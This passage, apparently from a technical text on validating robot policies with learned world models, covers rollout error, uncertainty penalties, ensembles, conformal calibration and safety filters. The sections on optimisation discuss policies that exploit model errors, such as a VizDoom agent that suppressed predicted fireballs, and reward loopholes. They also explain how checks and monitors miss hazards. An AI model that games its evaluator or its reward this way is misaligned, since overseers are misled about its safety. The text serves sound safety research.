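Both margins are smaller over a shorter horizon. Over five steps instead of 50, the probability margin falls from ten points to one, and the largest position error with L = 1.1 falls from 1.16 metres to about six millimetres. A shield that starts each rollout from the robot's current real state keeps the margins of each check small throughout the crossing, because each new observation removes the accumulated error. The probability margins for ten successive five-step checks still add up to ten points over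 the whole crossing, but the robot can stop after any check.

Janner and colleagues used short rollouts to train policies for simulated walking and running robots. Each rollout started from a state recorded in the real environment, and the current policy then acted in the model for k steps. Under their first bound, the best k was zero, which means not using the model. That bound assumed that the model's accuracy would fall steeply as the policy changed. When they replaced this assumption with an error measured under the new policy, short rollouts came out best, as long as the model was accurate enough.

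The experiments were consistent with this. On a task with a one-legged hopping robot, the best results came from rollouts that grew from one step to 15 during training, though one-step rollouts kept much of the benefit. The model was accurate enough to use for 200 steps, but training on rollouts of that length worked less well, and 500-step rollouts were too inaccurate for effective learning. Janner and colleagues also replayed the commands from a 450-step hopping sequence in the model 1,000 times. The predictions spread out, and the regular hopping motion gradually became unrecognisable. A policy that reacted to each predicted state might have corrected some of those errors.

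They aimed to train policies that earn high rewards, but a short horizon causes much more trouble in a safety check. Suppose the robot drives over a loose strap at step 3 and its load slides off at step 40. If a five-step rollout starts before the robot reaches the strap, it ends long before the load falls. A rollout that starts at step 36 shows the fall, but by then it may be too late to prevent it.

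In the training method of Janner and colleagues, a learned Q-function estimates the rewards after the rollout ends. Goodall and Belardinelli's safety critic does the same for future costs, but it returns only a number, so it can't show the load falling. It also has to learn from data in which loads rarely fell.

The engineer can still learn from an inaccurate long rollout if it shows a harm. The bound limits overestimates as well as underestimates, so if the load falls in 30% of a very large number of predicted 50-step runs and the margin is ten percentage points, the real probability is at least about 20%. A long rollout without harm is much weaker evidence. It would therefore make sense to investigate every harm that appears in a long rollout, but to base approvals on short ones wherever the robot can stop in time.

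### Errors that a small average hides

Some errors reverse the verdict but barely affect a model's average error, so the engineer may choose a model without noticing them.

The model may leave a hazard out of its state. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*, trained networks to compress images from two video games. The network reproduced unimportant brick patterns on the side walls in a shooting game, but failed to reproduce road tiles in a racing game where the reward came from driving over them. The compression networks had no information about the reward, so their training did not prioritise the details that mattered to the task. In an aisle image the size of theirs, 64 by 64 pixels, a person's forearm might cover 40 of the 4,096 pixels, so a model could replace it with shelf and still get 99% of the image right.

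An omission like this usually causes the check to miss a hazard, as with the blue square that vanished from the small Sokoban model. In their survey of world-model safety, Wang and colleagues describe a hypothetical robot approaching a hidden obstacle. The robot's internal state loses the obstacle's location, so the model predicts a clear path and the robot reacts too late to stop. The check can also raise a false alarm if the model's memory still contains a person who has left the aisle.

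Rare events can disappear from predicted trajectories even if the state contains everything relevant. The model in the shooting game predicted the probability that the agent would die at each step. Ha and Schmidhuber ended a simulated game only if this probability was above 50%, because they found this more stable than drawing the outcome at random. That may be reasonable for training, but it would be dangerous in a safety check. If an agent has a 20% chance of dying at each of ten steps, it will survive all ten only about 11% of the time, but with the cut-off it survives every simulated game. The cut-off can also cause false alarms, since it turns a 60% chance of death into a certainty.

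A model may also average several possible futures into one. Suppose the person is equally likely to stay at the shelf, 1.6 metres from the robot's path, or to step back to 0.4 metres from it. A network trained to minimise squared error will predict the average, which is one metre. The path passes the one-metre rule, although it would break the rule half the time. Now suppose the person stands in the robot's path and is equally likely to step 1.2 metres to the left or right. The average position is still in the path, so the model predicts a collision that happens in neither future. Ha and Schmidhuber used a predictor that outputs a mixture of distributions, partly to avoid this problem, because a monster in the game either shoots or doesn't.

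People's reactions to the robot are particularly hard to learn from old recordings. Suppose the warehouse used to have a loud, slow robot, and people moved away when they heard it coming. A model trained on those recordings may predict that they will also move away from its quiet replacement, and the check would miss the collision when they don't. If people walked up to the old robot to load it by hand, the model may predict that they will walk up to the new one too, and the check would raise a false alarm.

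The engineer is much more likely to hear about false alarms than missed hazards. Each false alarm stops the robot, and someone has to review it. When the check misses a hazard, the robot drives on, and usually nothing bad happens that day. After a few months, her records could contain dozens of false alarms and no missed hazards, and she might conclude that the check is too strict.

### Why optimisation finds the errors

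The model errors discussed so far are unrelated to the policy's objective, but that changes when someone uses the model to choose or train the policy.

Suppose an engineer has 1,000 candidate policies, each with a true collision probability of 5%. The model's estimates are normally distributed around 5% with a standard deviation of one percentage point, so its errors average zero. The lowest of 1,000 such estimates is typically about 3.2 standard deviations below the mean. If she picks the policy with the lowest estimate, it will therefore appear to have a collision probability of about 1.8%. Running it another 30,000 times in the same model won't correct this, because the error comes from the model, not from sampling.

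Training a policy in a model has the same effect on a larger scale, because each update reinforces whatever earned a high predicted reward. Some of that reward comes from good driving, and some comes from model exploitation, where the policy benefits from the model's errors. The policy is therefore likely to look safest in the model it was trained in. An independent test of the model on ordinary behaviour may not reveal the problem, because the policy has moved away from that behaviour.

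In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) collected 26 accounts of AI systems that surprised their developers, including several that found loopholes in their rewards or training environments. They write that models trained with reinforcement learning are especially prone to finding such loopholes. With a learned model of the environment, even a perfect reward wouldn't prevent this, because the loophole is in the simulated world.

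For the aisle robot, training would mainly exploit the model's errors about collisions. The reward penalises collisions, so training favours paths on which the model fails to predict one. The reward doesn't penalise close passes, so training doesn't directly favour errors in the predicted distance to people, and a judge may well see a close pass in the predicted trajectory. If the designers add a penalty for close passes, the policy should improve, but training would then also favour paths on which the model overestimates that distance.

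### The agent that stopped the monsters from shooting

The best-known case of model exploitation comes from the shooting game in Ha and Schmidhuber's experiments, a level of VizDoom in which monsters across a room throw fireballs at the agent. The agent can move left, move right or stay where it is. It gets one point for each step it survives, up to a maximum of 2,100, which takes about a minute. Ha and Schmidhuber trained it without letting it practise in the real game:

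1. They recorded 10,000 games played by a random policy.
2. They trained one network to compress each image into 64 numbers, and another to predict how those numbers would change and whether the agent would die.
3. They evolved a small controller with 1,088 parameters to survive for as long as possible in the predicted game.
4. They ran the finished controller in the real game.

In early experiments for *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018), the agent learned to move so that the predicted monsters never threw a fireball in some games. When a fireball did begin to form, the agent's movements made it disappear. The longer version of the paper compares this to having superpowers. The same movements did not stop the real monsters from throwing fireballs.

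The controller also received the prediction network's hidden state as input. Ha and Schmidhuber compare this to giving a player access to all of the game engine's memory. This access made the errors easier to find, because the controller could respond directly to the numbers that determined what the monsters would do next.

Ha and Schmidhuber tried to fix this by making the predicted game more random. The network produced a range of possible next states, and a setting called the temperature controlled how randomly it picked one. At a low temperature it nearly always picked the most likely state, and raising the temperature made it pick unlikely ones more often. They trained a controller at each of five temperatures and tested each one in 100 real games. The table gives the average number of steps survived, with the standard deviation.

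| Temperature | Score in the learned game | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random policy | – | 210 ± 108 |

At a temperature of 0.10, a judge who watched the learned game would have seen the agent survive for nearly the full minute. In the real game it died after less than six seconds on average, slightly sooner than an agent that moved at random. An engineer who picked the controller with the highest score in the learned game would have picked the worst one in the table.

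The vanishing fireballs are clearer evidence of exploitation than the low-temperature scores. Ha and Schmidhuber explain that at a temperature of 0.10, the predicted monsters never shot, whatever the agent did. The network could no longer switch from waiting to shooting, because waiting was always more likely. Any policy would have scored well, so the controller had nothing to exploit and didn't need to learn to dodge. This is an extreme case of rare events disappearing.

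A higher temperature helped with both problems. The monsters began to shoot, so the agent had to learn to dodge. The agent also found it harder to suppress a fireball with a precise series of movements, because the network might draw a different next state each time. The fireballs moved less predictably than real ones, and the agent sometimes died for no visible reason. At a temperature of 1.15, the learned game was harder than the real one, so the predicted score was too low. At 1.30, the learned game was so hard that the agent adopted a more cautious strategy, with a lower but steadier score.

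An engineer who could not test in the real game could not have known that 1.15 was the best temperature, because scores in the learned game only fall as the temperature rises.

Wellmer and Kwok (2021), in *Dropout's Dream Land*, report in a footnote that they could not reproduce the temperature results, but they found a similar benefit from another kind of randomness. They trained a model with dropout, which switches off a random selection of a network's units, and kept it on while the controller practised, so that each step took place in a slightly different version of the model. In the racing game, their controller scored an average of 610 on the real track, compared with 388 for one trained in an ordinary model, although the dropout model was less accurate on test data.

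Wellmer and Kwok's other experiments suggest that the gain came from the variety among versions. When they averaged the predictions of several versions at each step, which produces a single model again, the controller scored −53, the same as a random policy. Adding a little random noise to the ordinary model raised the score only from 388 to 442. They suspect that a controller can't easily exploit an error that appears in one version but not the next.

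In the aisle example, the engineer could run the finished policy in a randomised model to see whether its good results depend on the original model's particular errors. If a little randomness sharply increases the predicted collisions, something is probably wrong. But randomness can't add a person missing from the model's state, and too much of it will make the model predict crashes even for a safe robot.

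A policy does not always exploit its model's errors. Janner and colleagues found that a trained hopping policy's rewards in the model were highly correlated with its rewards in the actual environment. Across their tasks, the model tended to predict too little reward. They attribute the lack of exploitation to short rollouts, which gave the policy few opportunities to benefit from errors. Their method also kept collecting data with the latest policy, so the model could learn from the places the policy went, whereas a safety check before any real run can't collect such data.

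### Checking with a second model

One precaution is to train the policy in one model and check it in another. If the policy learns actions that make people disappear only from the training model's predictions, the second model's predictions will still include them.

How much a second model helps depends on how often both models make the same mistake. Suppose each one passes 10% of unsafe policies. If their mistakes are independent, both will pass only 1%. But suppose 5% of unsafe policies involve a hazard that is missing from both models' training data, such as a person crouching behind a pallet, and both models always miss it. If each model still passes 10% overall and their other mistakes are independent, both will pass about 5.3% of unsafe policies.

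Wang and colleagues warn that a policy and its evaluator can share these failures when they use the same data or internal representations. Two networks with different random starting weights may seem independent, but if both were trained on the same recordings, and those recordings don't include the crouching person, both would predict a clear path. The engineer might then take their agreement as confirmation.

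Wellmer and Kwok provide some indirect evidence. They trained two models of the racing game on the same recordings, with different starting weights and the data in a different order. A controller trained in both, switching models between games, scored 402 on the real track, hardly more than the 388 scored by a controller trained in one. The shared recordings may not be the main reason for the small improvement, because the controller also had to cope with two incompatible sets of hidden states. The experiment also tested training with two models, while the engineer wants to use the second one only for checking.

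To make the checking model more independent, the engineer could train it on recordings from other warehouses, other policies or other kinds of sensor. She should include recordings in which people crouch, step backwards or ignore the robot. A simulator built from physical equations would have different weaknesses, because its assumptions about people might be crude but wouldn't come from the same recordings. Wang and colleagues note that such a simulator's assumptions may be explicit, while a learned simulator depends on its data and on how well it generalises.

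A stricter check also produces more false alarms. If a policy must pass in both models, and 5% of safe policies fail in each model independently of the other, the check will reject almost 10% of them.

The second model also loses its independence if she uses it too often. Suppose it passes 10% of unsafe policies, and she revises and resubmits the policy each time it is rejected. If she submits 20 unsafe versions with unrelated faults, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. She has then optimised the policy against the second model by hand. It would be safer to use the second model during development and keep a third, based on unused recordings, for a single final check.

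## Detecting when the model cannot be trusted

A check that can only pass or reject a policy must do one or the other even when its model has no basis for predicting what will happen. It is safer to let the check abstain, so that the engineer can decide what to do. This requires a measure of how reliable the model is in the states the policy is about to visit.

### Randomness and ignorance

Suppose half of all people at the shelf step back as the robot approaches, and the model has learned this from thousands of recordings. It can't predict what any one person will do, but about half of its simulated runs break the one-metre rule. The engineer can reject the policy on that evidence. More recordings wouldn't make people more predictable, and the simulated runs already account for the randomness.

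Now suppose someone is kneeling in the aisle, and none of the recordings show anyone kneeling. The model may again give a 50% chance that the person will move, but this number depends on how the network happens to extrapolate. The true chance could be 0% or 100%. More simulated runs wouldn't make the estimate more accurate, so the check should abstain.

Wang and colleagues use the standard names for these: aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the environment, and epistemic uncertainty, which comes from the model's limited knowledge. A check that abstained because of aleatoric uncertainty would be useless in a busy aisle, where the outcome of a crossing is always uncertain, even when the risk is well known.

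### Measuring disagreement between models

The usual way to detect ignorance is to train several models, called an ensemble, and see where they disagree:

1. Train perhaps five models on the same recordings, each with different random starting weights. Each model can also get a different random sample of the recordings.
2. Run the same policy from the same starting state in every model.
3. At each step, measure how far apart the models' predictions are.
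4. Abstain if the difference exceeds a threshold.

The models' predictions tend to differ more where there are fewer recordings, because the data constrain them less and the starting weights have more influence.

If the models are random, two rollouts can also diverge because the person happened to step back in only one of them. The engineer should therefore run each model many times, or give every model the same state and command and compare the probabilities they predict. The table gives the chance that the person moves according to four models, and shows why the average isn't enough.

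| Person | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing, as in the recordings | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Kneeling | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 50% |

Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, use a measure that separates the two cases:

$$u = H\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} f_k\right) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} H(f_k)$$

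Here f_k is model k's prediction, and H is entropy, which measures how spread out a prediction is. Entropy is one bit for a 50% chance and zero for a certainty. For the standing person, the average prediction and each model's prediction have one bit of entropy, so u is 0. For the kneeling person, the average prediction has one bit but the individual predictions have none, so u is 1.

### Penalties for unfamiliar states

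Offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns only from a fixed set of recordings, depends heavily on such measures because the agent can't correct its model with new experience. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, train the policy in the model but subtract a penalty from the reward:

$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\,u(s,a)$$

The coefficient λ sets how much reward the agent loses for each unit of uncertainty. In the aisle, the straight path has a value of 5, and a wider path that takes 53 steps has a value of 4.7. Suppose the uncertainty u is 0.05 in each of the nine steps near the person and zero elsewhere, and λ is 10. The straight path's value drops by 9 × 10 × 0.05 = 4.5 to 0.5, so the agent learns to take the wider path.

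Yu and colleagues prove that if the error estimate u is never smaller than the model's true error, and the penalty weight λ is large enough to cover the effect of that error on later rewards, the penalised total reward is a lower bound on the real total. A policy then cannot gain by exploiting the model's errors, because the penalty is at least as large as any reward it could get from them.

However, no known u is guaranteed to be large enough. In practice, *MOPO* uses the largest standard deviation that any model in the ensemble predicts, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that this has no theoretical guarantee. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says the penalty in such methods typically measures ignorance, based on disagreement, but *MOPO*'s penalty was meant to capture both ignorance and randomness. *MOPO*'s penalty would be a poor rule for abstaining in the example above.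 Each model predicts a range of outcomes for the standing person, so the penalty is large, but a single outcome for the kneeling person, so the penalty is zero. *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024) lists alternatives, including the largest disagreement between models, and calls all of them heuristics.

Even this crude penalty helped agents earn reward. *MOPO* had a higher average score than the method it is based on, by Janner and colleagues, on 11 of 12 standard sets of recordings of simulated robots. In another test, a four-legged robot had to run at a 30-degree angle after learning only from recordings collected for the task of running straight ahead. Its average return was 2,531 with the penalty and 14 with the older method.

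One disadvantage of using a penalty for a safety check is that enough reward can outweigh it. *MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) uses a hard limit instead. It classes a state-action pair as "known" only if the model's error there is guaranteed to be below a limit α. If a rollout reaches an unknown pair, it goes to a state called HALT, where it stays and keeps receiving a large negative reward. In practice, the method counts a pair as unknown when the predictions of the models in its ensemble differ by more than a threshold (*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, 2025).

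The engineer can adapt this by counting every rollout that reaches an unknown pair as a collision. The Tε bound then applies with α in place of ε, and α has to bound the model's error only on known pairs. Suppose none of 300 rollouts ends in a collision but six reach an unknown pair. The 95% upper limit for six out of 300 is about 4%. If α is 0.0002, model error over 50 steps adds one percentage point, which raises the limit on the real collision probability to about 5%. This limit is valid only if the model's error stays within α on every pair the test classifies as known, and a test based on disagreement between models does not guarantee that for any particular α.

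### When all the models agree and are wrong

Suppose five models predict that the robot will pass the person at distances of 1.48, 1.49, 1.50, 1.51 and 1.52 metres. They learned from recordings in which people moved aside for a louder robot. This time, the person stays put and the real distance is 0.4 metres. For any ensemble,

$$\text{average squared error} = \text{spread}^2 + (\text{average prediction} - \text{truth})^2$$

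Here the spread of the predictions is about 1.4 centimetres, but the average prediction is wrong by 1.1 metres. The engineer can see only the spread before the crossing. A large spread is a good reason to abstain, but a small one is weak evidence that the model is right.

The models in an ensemble can also all miss the same thing. Seo and colleagues trained their ensemble on latent states from a single world model, so if that model leaves out a person, every member of the ensemble will miss that person too. They warn that a prediction can be wrong or biased even when the ensemble classifies the transition as familiar.

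A predicted state can look familiar even when the prediction makes no sense. Seo and colleagues describe a simulated car driving into a forbidden region that was missing from the training data. In the model's predicted images, the car suddenly jumped out of the region to a safe place, so the final image looked ordinary on its own. It is therefore better to check whether the model can reliably predict the result of a given action in a given state than whether the predicted state resembles the training data.

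Seo and colleagues compared both approaches in a version of this task where the training data contained no failures. A filter based only on the familiarity of latent states detected 56% of the unsafe states. Measuring the familiarity of states and actions together raised this to 87%, and measuring disagreement between predictions of the next state raised it to 95%.

### Calibrating the model against past runs

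The engineer can use a method called conformal prediction to find out how many centimetres the prediction may be off, which disagreement doesn't measure. She compares the model's predictions with real crossings. Suppose she has recordings of 99 comparable crossings that she didn't use to train the model.

1. For each crossing, she generates a predicted path from the starting state, in the same way as she would for a new crossing.
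2. She compares it with the recording at every step and writes down the largest error in the robot's position relative to the person.
3. She sorts the 99 errors and takes the 95th smallest. Suppose it is 0.3 metres.

If a new predicted path stays more than 0.3 metres from the person throughout, she can call it collision-free with 95% coverage. To meet the one-metre rule, the path has to stay at least 1.3 metres away.

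To see why this works, imagine adding the new crossing's error to the other 99. If the new crossing is like the old ones, its error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It exceeds the 95th smallest of the old errors only if it is among the five largest of the 100, which has a probability of 5%. In general, for N past runs and an accepted failure rate of α, the method takes the error with rank

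$$\lceil (1-\alpha)(N+1)\rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. The calculation doesn't depend on how the model works or how its errors accumulate. By using only the largest error from each crossing, it also avoids the problem that errors in successive steps are related.

With 95% coverage, one crossing in 20 can still have a larger error. Using the largest of the 99 errors would raise the coverage to 99%, and reaching 99.9% would require at least 999 recordings. The 95% figure is also an average over all the sets of recordings she might have collected. Seo and colleagues give the distribution of the true coverage for one fixed set, which in this example implies a 5% chance that it is below about 90% or 91%.

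The exceptions may also be concentrated in the most dangerous crossings. Suppose the person stepped back 1.2 metres in three of the 99 crossings, and the model never predicted it. The margin could still be 0.3 metres, which would be too small in the crossings where someone steps back. If this happened in ten crossings, the margin would be at least 1.2 metres, and the check would reject most safe paths. A separate calibration for crossings with someone near the path would help, but she would need about 99 recordings of those too.

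The check also doesn't pass every crossing. If it passes half of them, and that half includes every error above 0.3 metres, then 10% of the crossings it passes have an error that large.

The guarantee assumes that the runs are exchangeable, meaning that the new run could have come anywhere in the list of old ones. A new policy breaks this assumption if it drives faster or takes paths on which the model is less accurate. If the new policy doubles every error, the margin of 0.3 metres covers only the crossings whose error used to be below 0.15 metres, perhaps 70% of them. Moving to a warehouse with a smoother floor or different shelves can have the same effect.

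This seriously limits a check before the first run, because a new policy has no past runs. The engineer could collect 99 slow, supervised crossings with a dummy at the shelf, but the resulting margin would apply only to slow crossings past dummies.

### Filters that keep the robot in familiar states

Seo and colleagues combine disagreement and calibration in a safety filter, which overrides dangerous actions as a shield does. Their filter, UNISafe, treats unfamiliar transitions as failures. It gives each latent state z a safety margin

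$$\tilde\ell = \min\{\ell(z),\ \kappa(\theta-u)\}$$

where ℓ is a learned margin that is negative for known failures, u is the disagreement about the transition into the state, θ is the threshold, and κ sets the scale. The combined margin is negative if the state is a known failure or the transition is too unfamiliar.

The filter then has to know whether the robot can still avoid such states. For this, Seo and colleagues train a value function in the world model:

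$$V(z) = \min\left\{\tilde\ell,\ \max_a V(z')\right\}$$

Here z′ is the state that follows action a. V is the smallest margin the robot will meet if it acts as safely as possible from now on, so a negative value means it can no longer avoid a failure or an unfamiliar transition. If the policy's next action leads to a state whose value is too low, a separate safety policy takes over. A shield repeats its lookahead before each action, whereas this filter does most of its computation in advance. In the aisle, the filter should turn or stop the robot while there is still room, even if the recordings don't show what happens close to a kneeling person.

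They set the threshold θ by conformal prediction on held-out recordings, allowing a few noisy steps in each one. The guarantee limits how often the filter mistakes familiar behaviour for unfamiliar. It doesn't limit how many unfamiliar transitions the filter will miss, because the calibration data contain none. In the car task, when the training data contained no failures, raising θ by 0.3 reduced the share of unsafe states that the filter recognised from 95% to 43%.

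Seo and colleagues then compared UNISafe with LatentSafe, a version of the filter that considers only known failures. They used a second car task, with 1,000 careful training runs and 50 random ones. LatentSafe classified 30% of unsafe states as safe, and UNISafe 5%. From 181 difficult starting positions, LatentSafe kept the car safe in 63% of runs and UNISafe in 82%.

In another simulation, a robot arm had to pull the middle block from a stack of three and leave the top block resting on the bottom one. Each result in the table covers 1,000 starting positions.

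| Filter | Safe success | Failure | Not finished in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| LatentSafe | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% |
| UNISafe without separating ignorance from randomness | 54% | 18% | 28% |

The version in the last row, which treated randomness as a reason for caution, had slightly fewer failures but left more than a quarter of the runs unfinished.

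Seo and colleagues also trained a policy for this task with a penalty similar to the one in *MOPO*. It failed in 63% of runs, and in 95% when the blocks varied in size, weight and friction. With UNISafe added, the failure rates were 26% and 36%. This supports using a hard limit for safety, though the failure rates are still high.

The results were more impressive on a real robot arm, which had to remove a block from a Jenga tower without knocking it over. Seo and colleagues replayed 50 recorded sequences of commands that had made the tower collapse. It collapsed in 8% of the replays with UNISafe and 82% with LatentSafe, even though they gave LatentSafe a more cautious setting. Because every sequence had made the tower collapse before, the replays don't show how often UNISafe would interrupt harmless ones. Seo and colleagues also say that UNISafe does not guarantee zero failures.

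### Comparing predictions with what happens

Once the policy is running, the engineer can compare the model's predictions with reality. Domberg and Schildbach (2025) do this with DreamerV3, a later version of Dreamer, in *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference*. At every step, the model predicts the next 16 observations. After those 16 steps, a program computes the average difference between the predictions and the real observations. Domberg and Schildbach propose an emergency stop, or another suitable response, if this error exceeds a threshold.

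Two experiments tested whether the prediction error would reveal sudden changes. A simulated walking robot kept falling after a 50% increase in gravity, and the error rose with each fall. Hitting a real 600-gram quadcopter with a broomstick produced a clear peak in the error, which disappeared once the quadcopter regained its balance.

One experiment shows how hard it can be to choose a threshold. A simulated arm picked up a ball and held it at a target, where the error settled at about 0.4. When Domberg and Schildbach tripled the elbow's gear ratio to imitate a defect, the error rose to about 1.0. But it had already peaked at about 1.5 while the healthy arm was picking up the ball, so a single threshold low enough to detect the defect would have stopped the healthy arm first. Separate thresholds for each part of the task, or for each joint, might work better. Some changes were also indistinguishable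 from noise in the average error, although they were often visible in individual measurements.

Domberg and Schildbach caution that a prediction error does not directly measure danger. A heavier load might make the aisle robot slower than predicted without making it less safe, while a small sideways error next to a person could be dangerous.

Monitoring can detect mistakes that every model in an ensemble shares, because it compares their predictions with what actually happens. But it can't replace the advance check, since it starts only once the policy is running. It can also be too slow. The full score for a prediction made at step 25 is available at step 41, ten steps after the aisle robot passes the person. Comparing single steps would be faster but noisier, and it still couldn't prevent an accident that happens within a single step.

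### Switching between a plan and a policy

A robot that has both a planner and a policy could use its plan where the model is reliable and the policy where it isn't. Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov (2025), in *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning*, present SPOWL, which switches between the two in order to reduce the effect of model errors. At each step, it compares the first action of a three-step plan with the action that a safety-trained policy would choose. It carries out the planned action only if

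$$\hat Q(z,a_{\text{plan}}) \ge \hat Q(z,a_{\pi}) \quad\text{and}\quad \hat Q_c(z,a_{\text{plan}}) \le \hat Q_c(z,a_{\pi})$$

Here a_π is the policy's action, Q̂ estimates future reward, and Q̂_c estimates future safety violations. The plan must therefore score at least as well as the policy's action on both estimates.

This rule doesn't measure the model's error. SPOWL learns the two estimates together with its world model from the same data, so it can confidently choose a bad plan if the cost estimate is wrong. In the example of the kneeling person, the estimated cost might be zero for both actions, and SPOWL would then choose between them based on reward. A switch based on model error would need a measure like the disagreement u.

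The method worked well for training agents. In a task where a simple robot had to reach goals while avoiding hazards, SPOWL's average safety cost per episode was 1.5, compared with 52.3 for a planner that ignored safety, and it earned almost as much reward. In a harder version, the costs were 4.8 and 179, but SPOWL earned only half as much reward as the planner. More than 60% of SPOWL's actions came from plans. Planning alone did well when the dynamics were simple, while the policy alone learned faster on a more complex, four-legged robot. Latyshev and colleagues say that SPOWL may still commit safety violations early in training.

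To forecast what this kind of robot will do, the engineer also has to simulate the switching rule. SPOWL always acts and has no option to abstain.

### What to do when the check abstains

The engineer can let the robot continue in a slower, more cautious way, ask a person to decide, or collect more data.

A slow fallback keeps the robot working, but at a quarter of its normal speed, it would take 200 steps to cross the aisle instead of 50. In Seo and colleagues' block task, the average run grew from 61 steps without a filter to 96 with UNISafe. With a different policy, trained by imitation, the filter reduced failures from 44% to 15% but raised the share of unfinished runs from 4% to 28%.

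The fallback also has to be safe in situations where the model is unreliable. In an extension of their filter, Seo and colleagues let the safety policy act only if the disagreement about its own action is below the threshold. Otherwise the robot halts and signals for help. For the aisle robot, a distance sensor that cuts power to the wheels would be a better last resort, because it doesn't depend on a learned model. Stopping is not safe for every machine, though, since a quadcopter that cuts its motors will fall.

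When the check abstains, the robot has to wait for a person to decide. If this happens on 10 of 500 crossings a day and each review takes five minutes, the reviews take 50 minutes a day. The reviewer should see the aisle through a live camera, since the model's predicted video may be unreliable in these cases. If almost every review ends in approval, reviewers may start to approve without looking carefully.

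More data is the only remedy that fills gaps in what the model has learned. Seo and colleagues trained the car's filters on 1,000 careful runs plus varying numbers of random ones. The table shows each filter's balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of safe states and the share of unsafe states it classified correctly.

| Random runs added | LatentSafe | UNISafe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 84% |
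| 10 | 79% | 93% |
| 50 | 84% | 93% |
| 100 | 75% | 92% |
| 500 | 97% | 97% |
| 1,000 | 97% | 97% |

With 500 random runs, the filter no longer needed to treat unfamiliar states as failures. But failures made up 6.7% of that training data, and the engineer can't collect equivalent data because the robot would have to hit people. She could record people kneeling, crouching and stepping back while the robot moves slowly under supervision, which would teach the model how people move but little about collisions. She then has to recalculate the conformal margin for the retrained model. She can reuse the 99 old crossings for this only if she kept them out of the new training data and they still resemble the crossings the robot is about to make.

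## How well predictions have matched real behaviour

The margin from the 99 old crossings shows only how far a predicted path may be off. Measuring how often the whole check, including its judge, reaches the right verdict requires comparing predictions with what policies really do. Researchers have done this for robot-arm policies run inside video models, and for language-model agents that operate computers or do simulated household tasks.

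### Rankings, failure rates and missed hazards

The Sokoban experiment scored predictions by whether they matched an agent's next five moves. A safety validation should report whether the model ranks policies correctly, whether its predicted failure rates are accurate, and what share of the real hazards it predicts. A model can do well on one measure and badly on another.

One measure of ranking is the mean maximum rank violation, or MMRV:

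$$\text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{j}\;|R_i-R_j|\,w_{ij}$$

Here R_i is the real success rate of policy i, n is the number of policies, and w_ij is 1 if the model puts policies i and j in the wrong order and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect ranking scores 0. The penalty for each mistake is the gap between the two policies' real success rates, so confusing two nearly equal policies adds little to the score. This is reasonable for choosing a useful policy, but it gives very little weight to rare accidents. Suppose one policy collides in one crossing out of 10,000 and another in one out of 100. If the model puts these two in the wrong order, the MMRV is only about 0.01, although one policy collides a hundred times as often as the other.

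The Pearson correlation measures how closely the predicted and real rates follow a straight line, and equals 1 when they fit any rising line exactly. Suppose three policies collide in 2%, 4% and 8% of real crossings, and the model predicts 0.2%, 0.4% and 0.8%. The correlation is 1 and the MMRV is 0, but the predicted rates are a tenth of the real ones. An engineer who relied on these predictions to keep collisions below 1% would approve all three policies.

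Even correct failure rates don't show whether the check catches the particular runs that go wrong. For that she needs counts like these, from an imaginary test on 1,000 crossings:

| | Hazard occurred | No hazard occurred | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model predicted a hazard | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Model predicted no hazard | 40 | 940 | 980 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The model is right in 950 of the 1,000 crossings, so its accuracy is 95%, but a program that answered "safe" every time would have the same accuracy. The model predicts only 10 of the 50 hazards, so its recall, the share of real hazards that it predicts, is 20%. Its precision, the share of its warnings that are correct, is 50%.

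Measuring recall takes many runs because only the hazardous ones count. If a test includes ten hazards and the model predicts them all, its miss rate on similar hazards could still be as high as 26%, using the exact 95% bound that the 3/N rule approximates.

### Eight robot policies in a video model

*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Gemini Robotics Team, 2025) reports one of the larger comparisons with real robots. The team further trained Veo 2, Google's video-generation model, on robot recordings. The model takes the current images and a sequence of future robot poses, and generates what the robot's four cameras would see. The policy then reacts to the generated images, as in the rollouts described earlier.

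The team tested eight versions of one policy on a two-armed robot. The tests covered five tasks, such as putting grapes into a compartment of a box, and 80 combinations of scene and instruction. Some instructions contained spelling mistakes or were in another language. Each rollout lasted eight seconds, and people marked each video as a success or a failure. Including the tests in altered scenes, the study used more than 1,600 real trials.

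The team reports that, in ordinary scenes, the model ranked the eight versions accurately and its predicted success rates had a strong linear correlation with the real ones. The predicted rates were too low, though, so an engineer could use them to pick the best version but couldn't take its failure rate directly from them.

She should also be careful with versions that perform almost equally well, because a success rate from 80 trials has a margin of error of up to about 11 percentage points either way.

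The model underestimated how often the policy would succeed, but it could still miss hazards. The team notes that its model still has difficulty with contact, especially with small objects. Suppose the predicted gripper fails to pick up a knife that the real gripper would pick up. The prediction counts as a failed task, which makes the predicted success rate too low, and it doesn't show the robot carrying the knife past a person's hand, as the real robot would.

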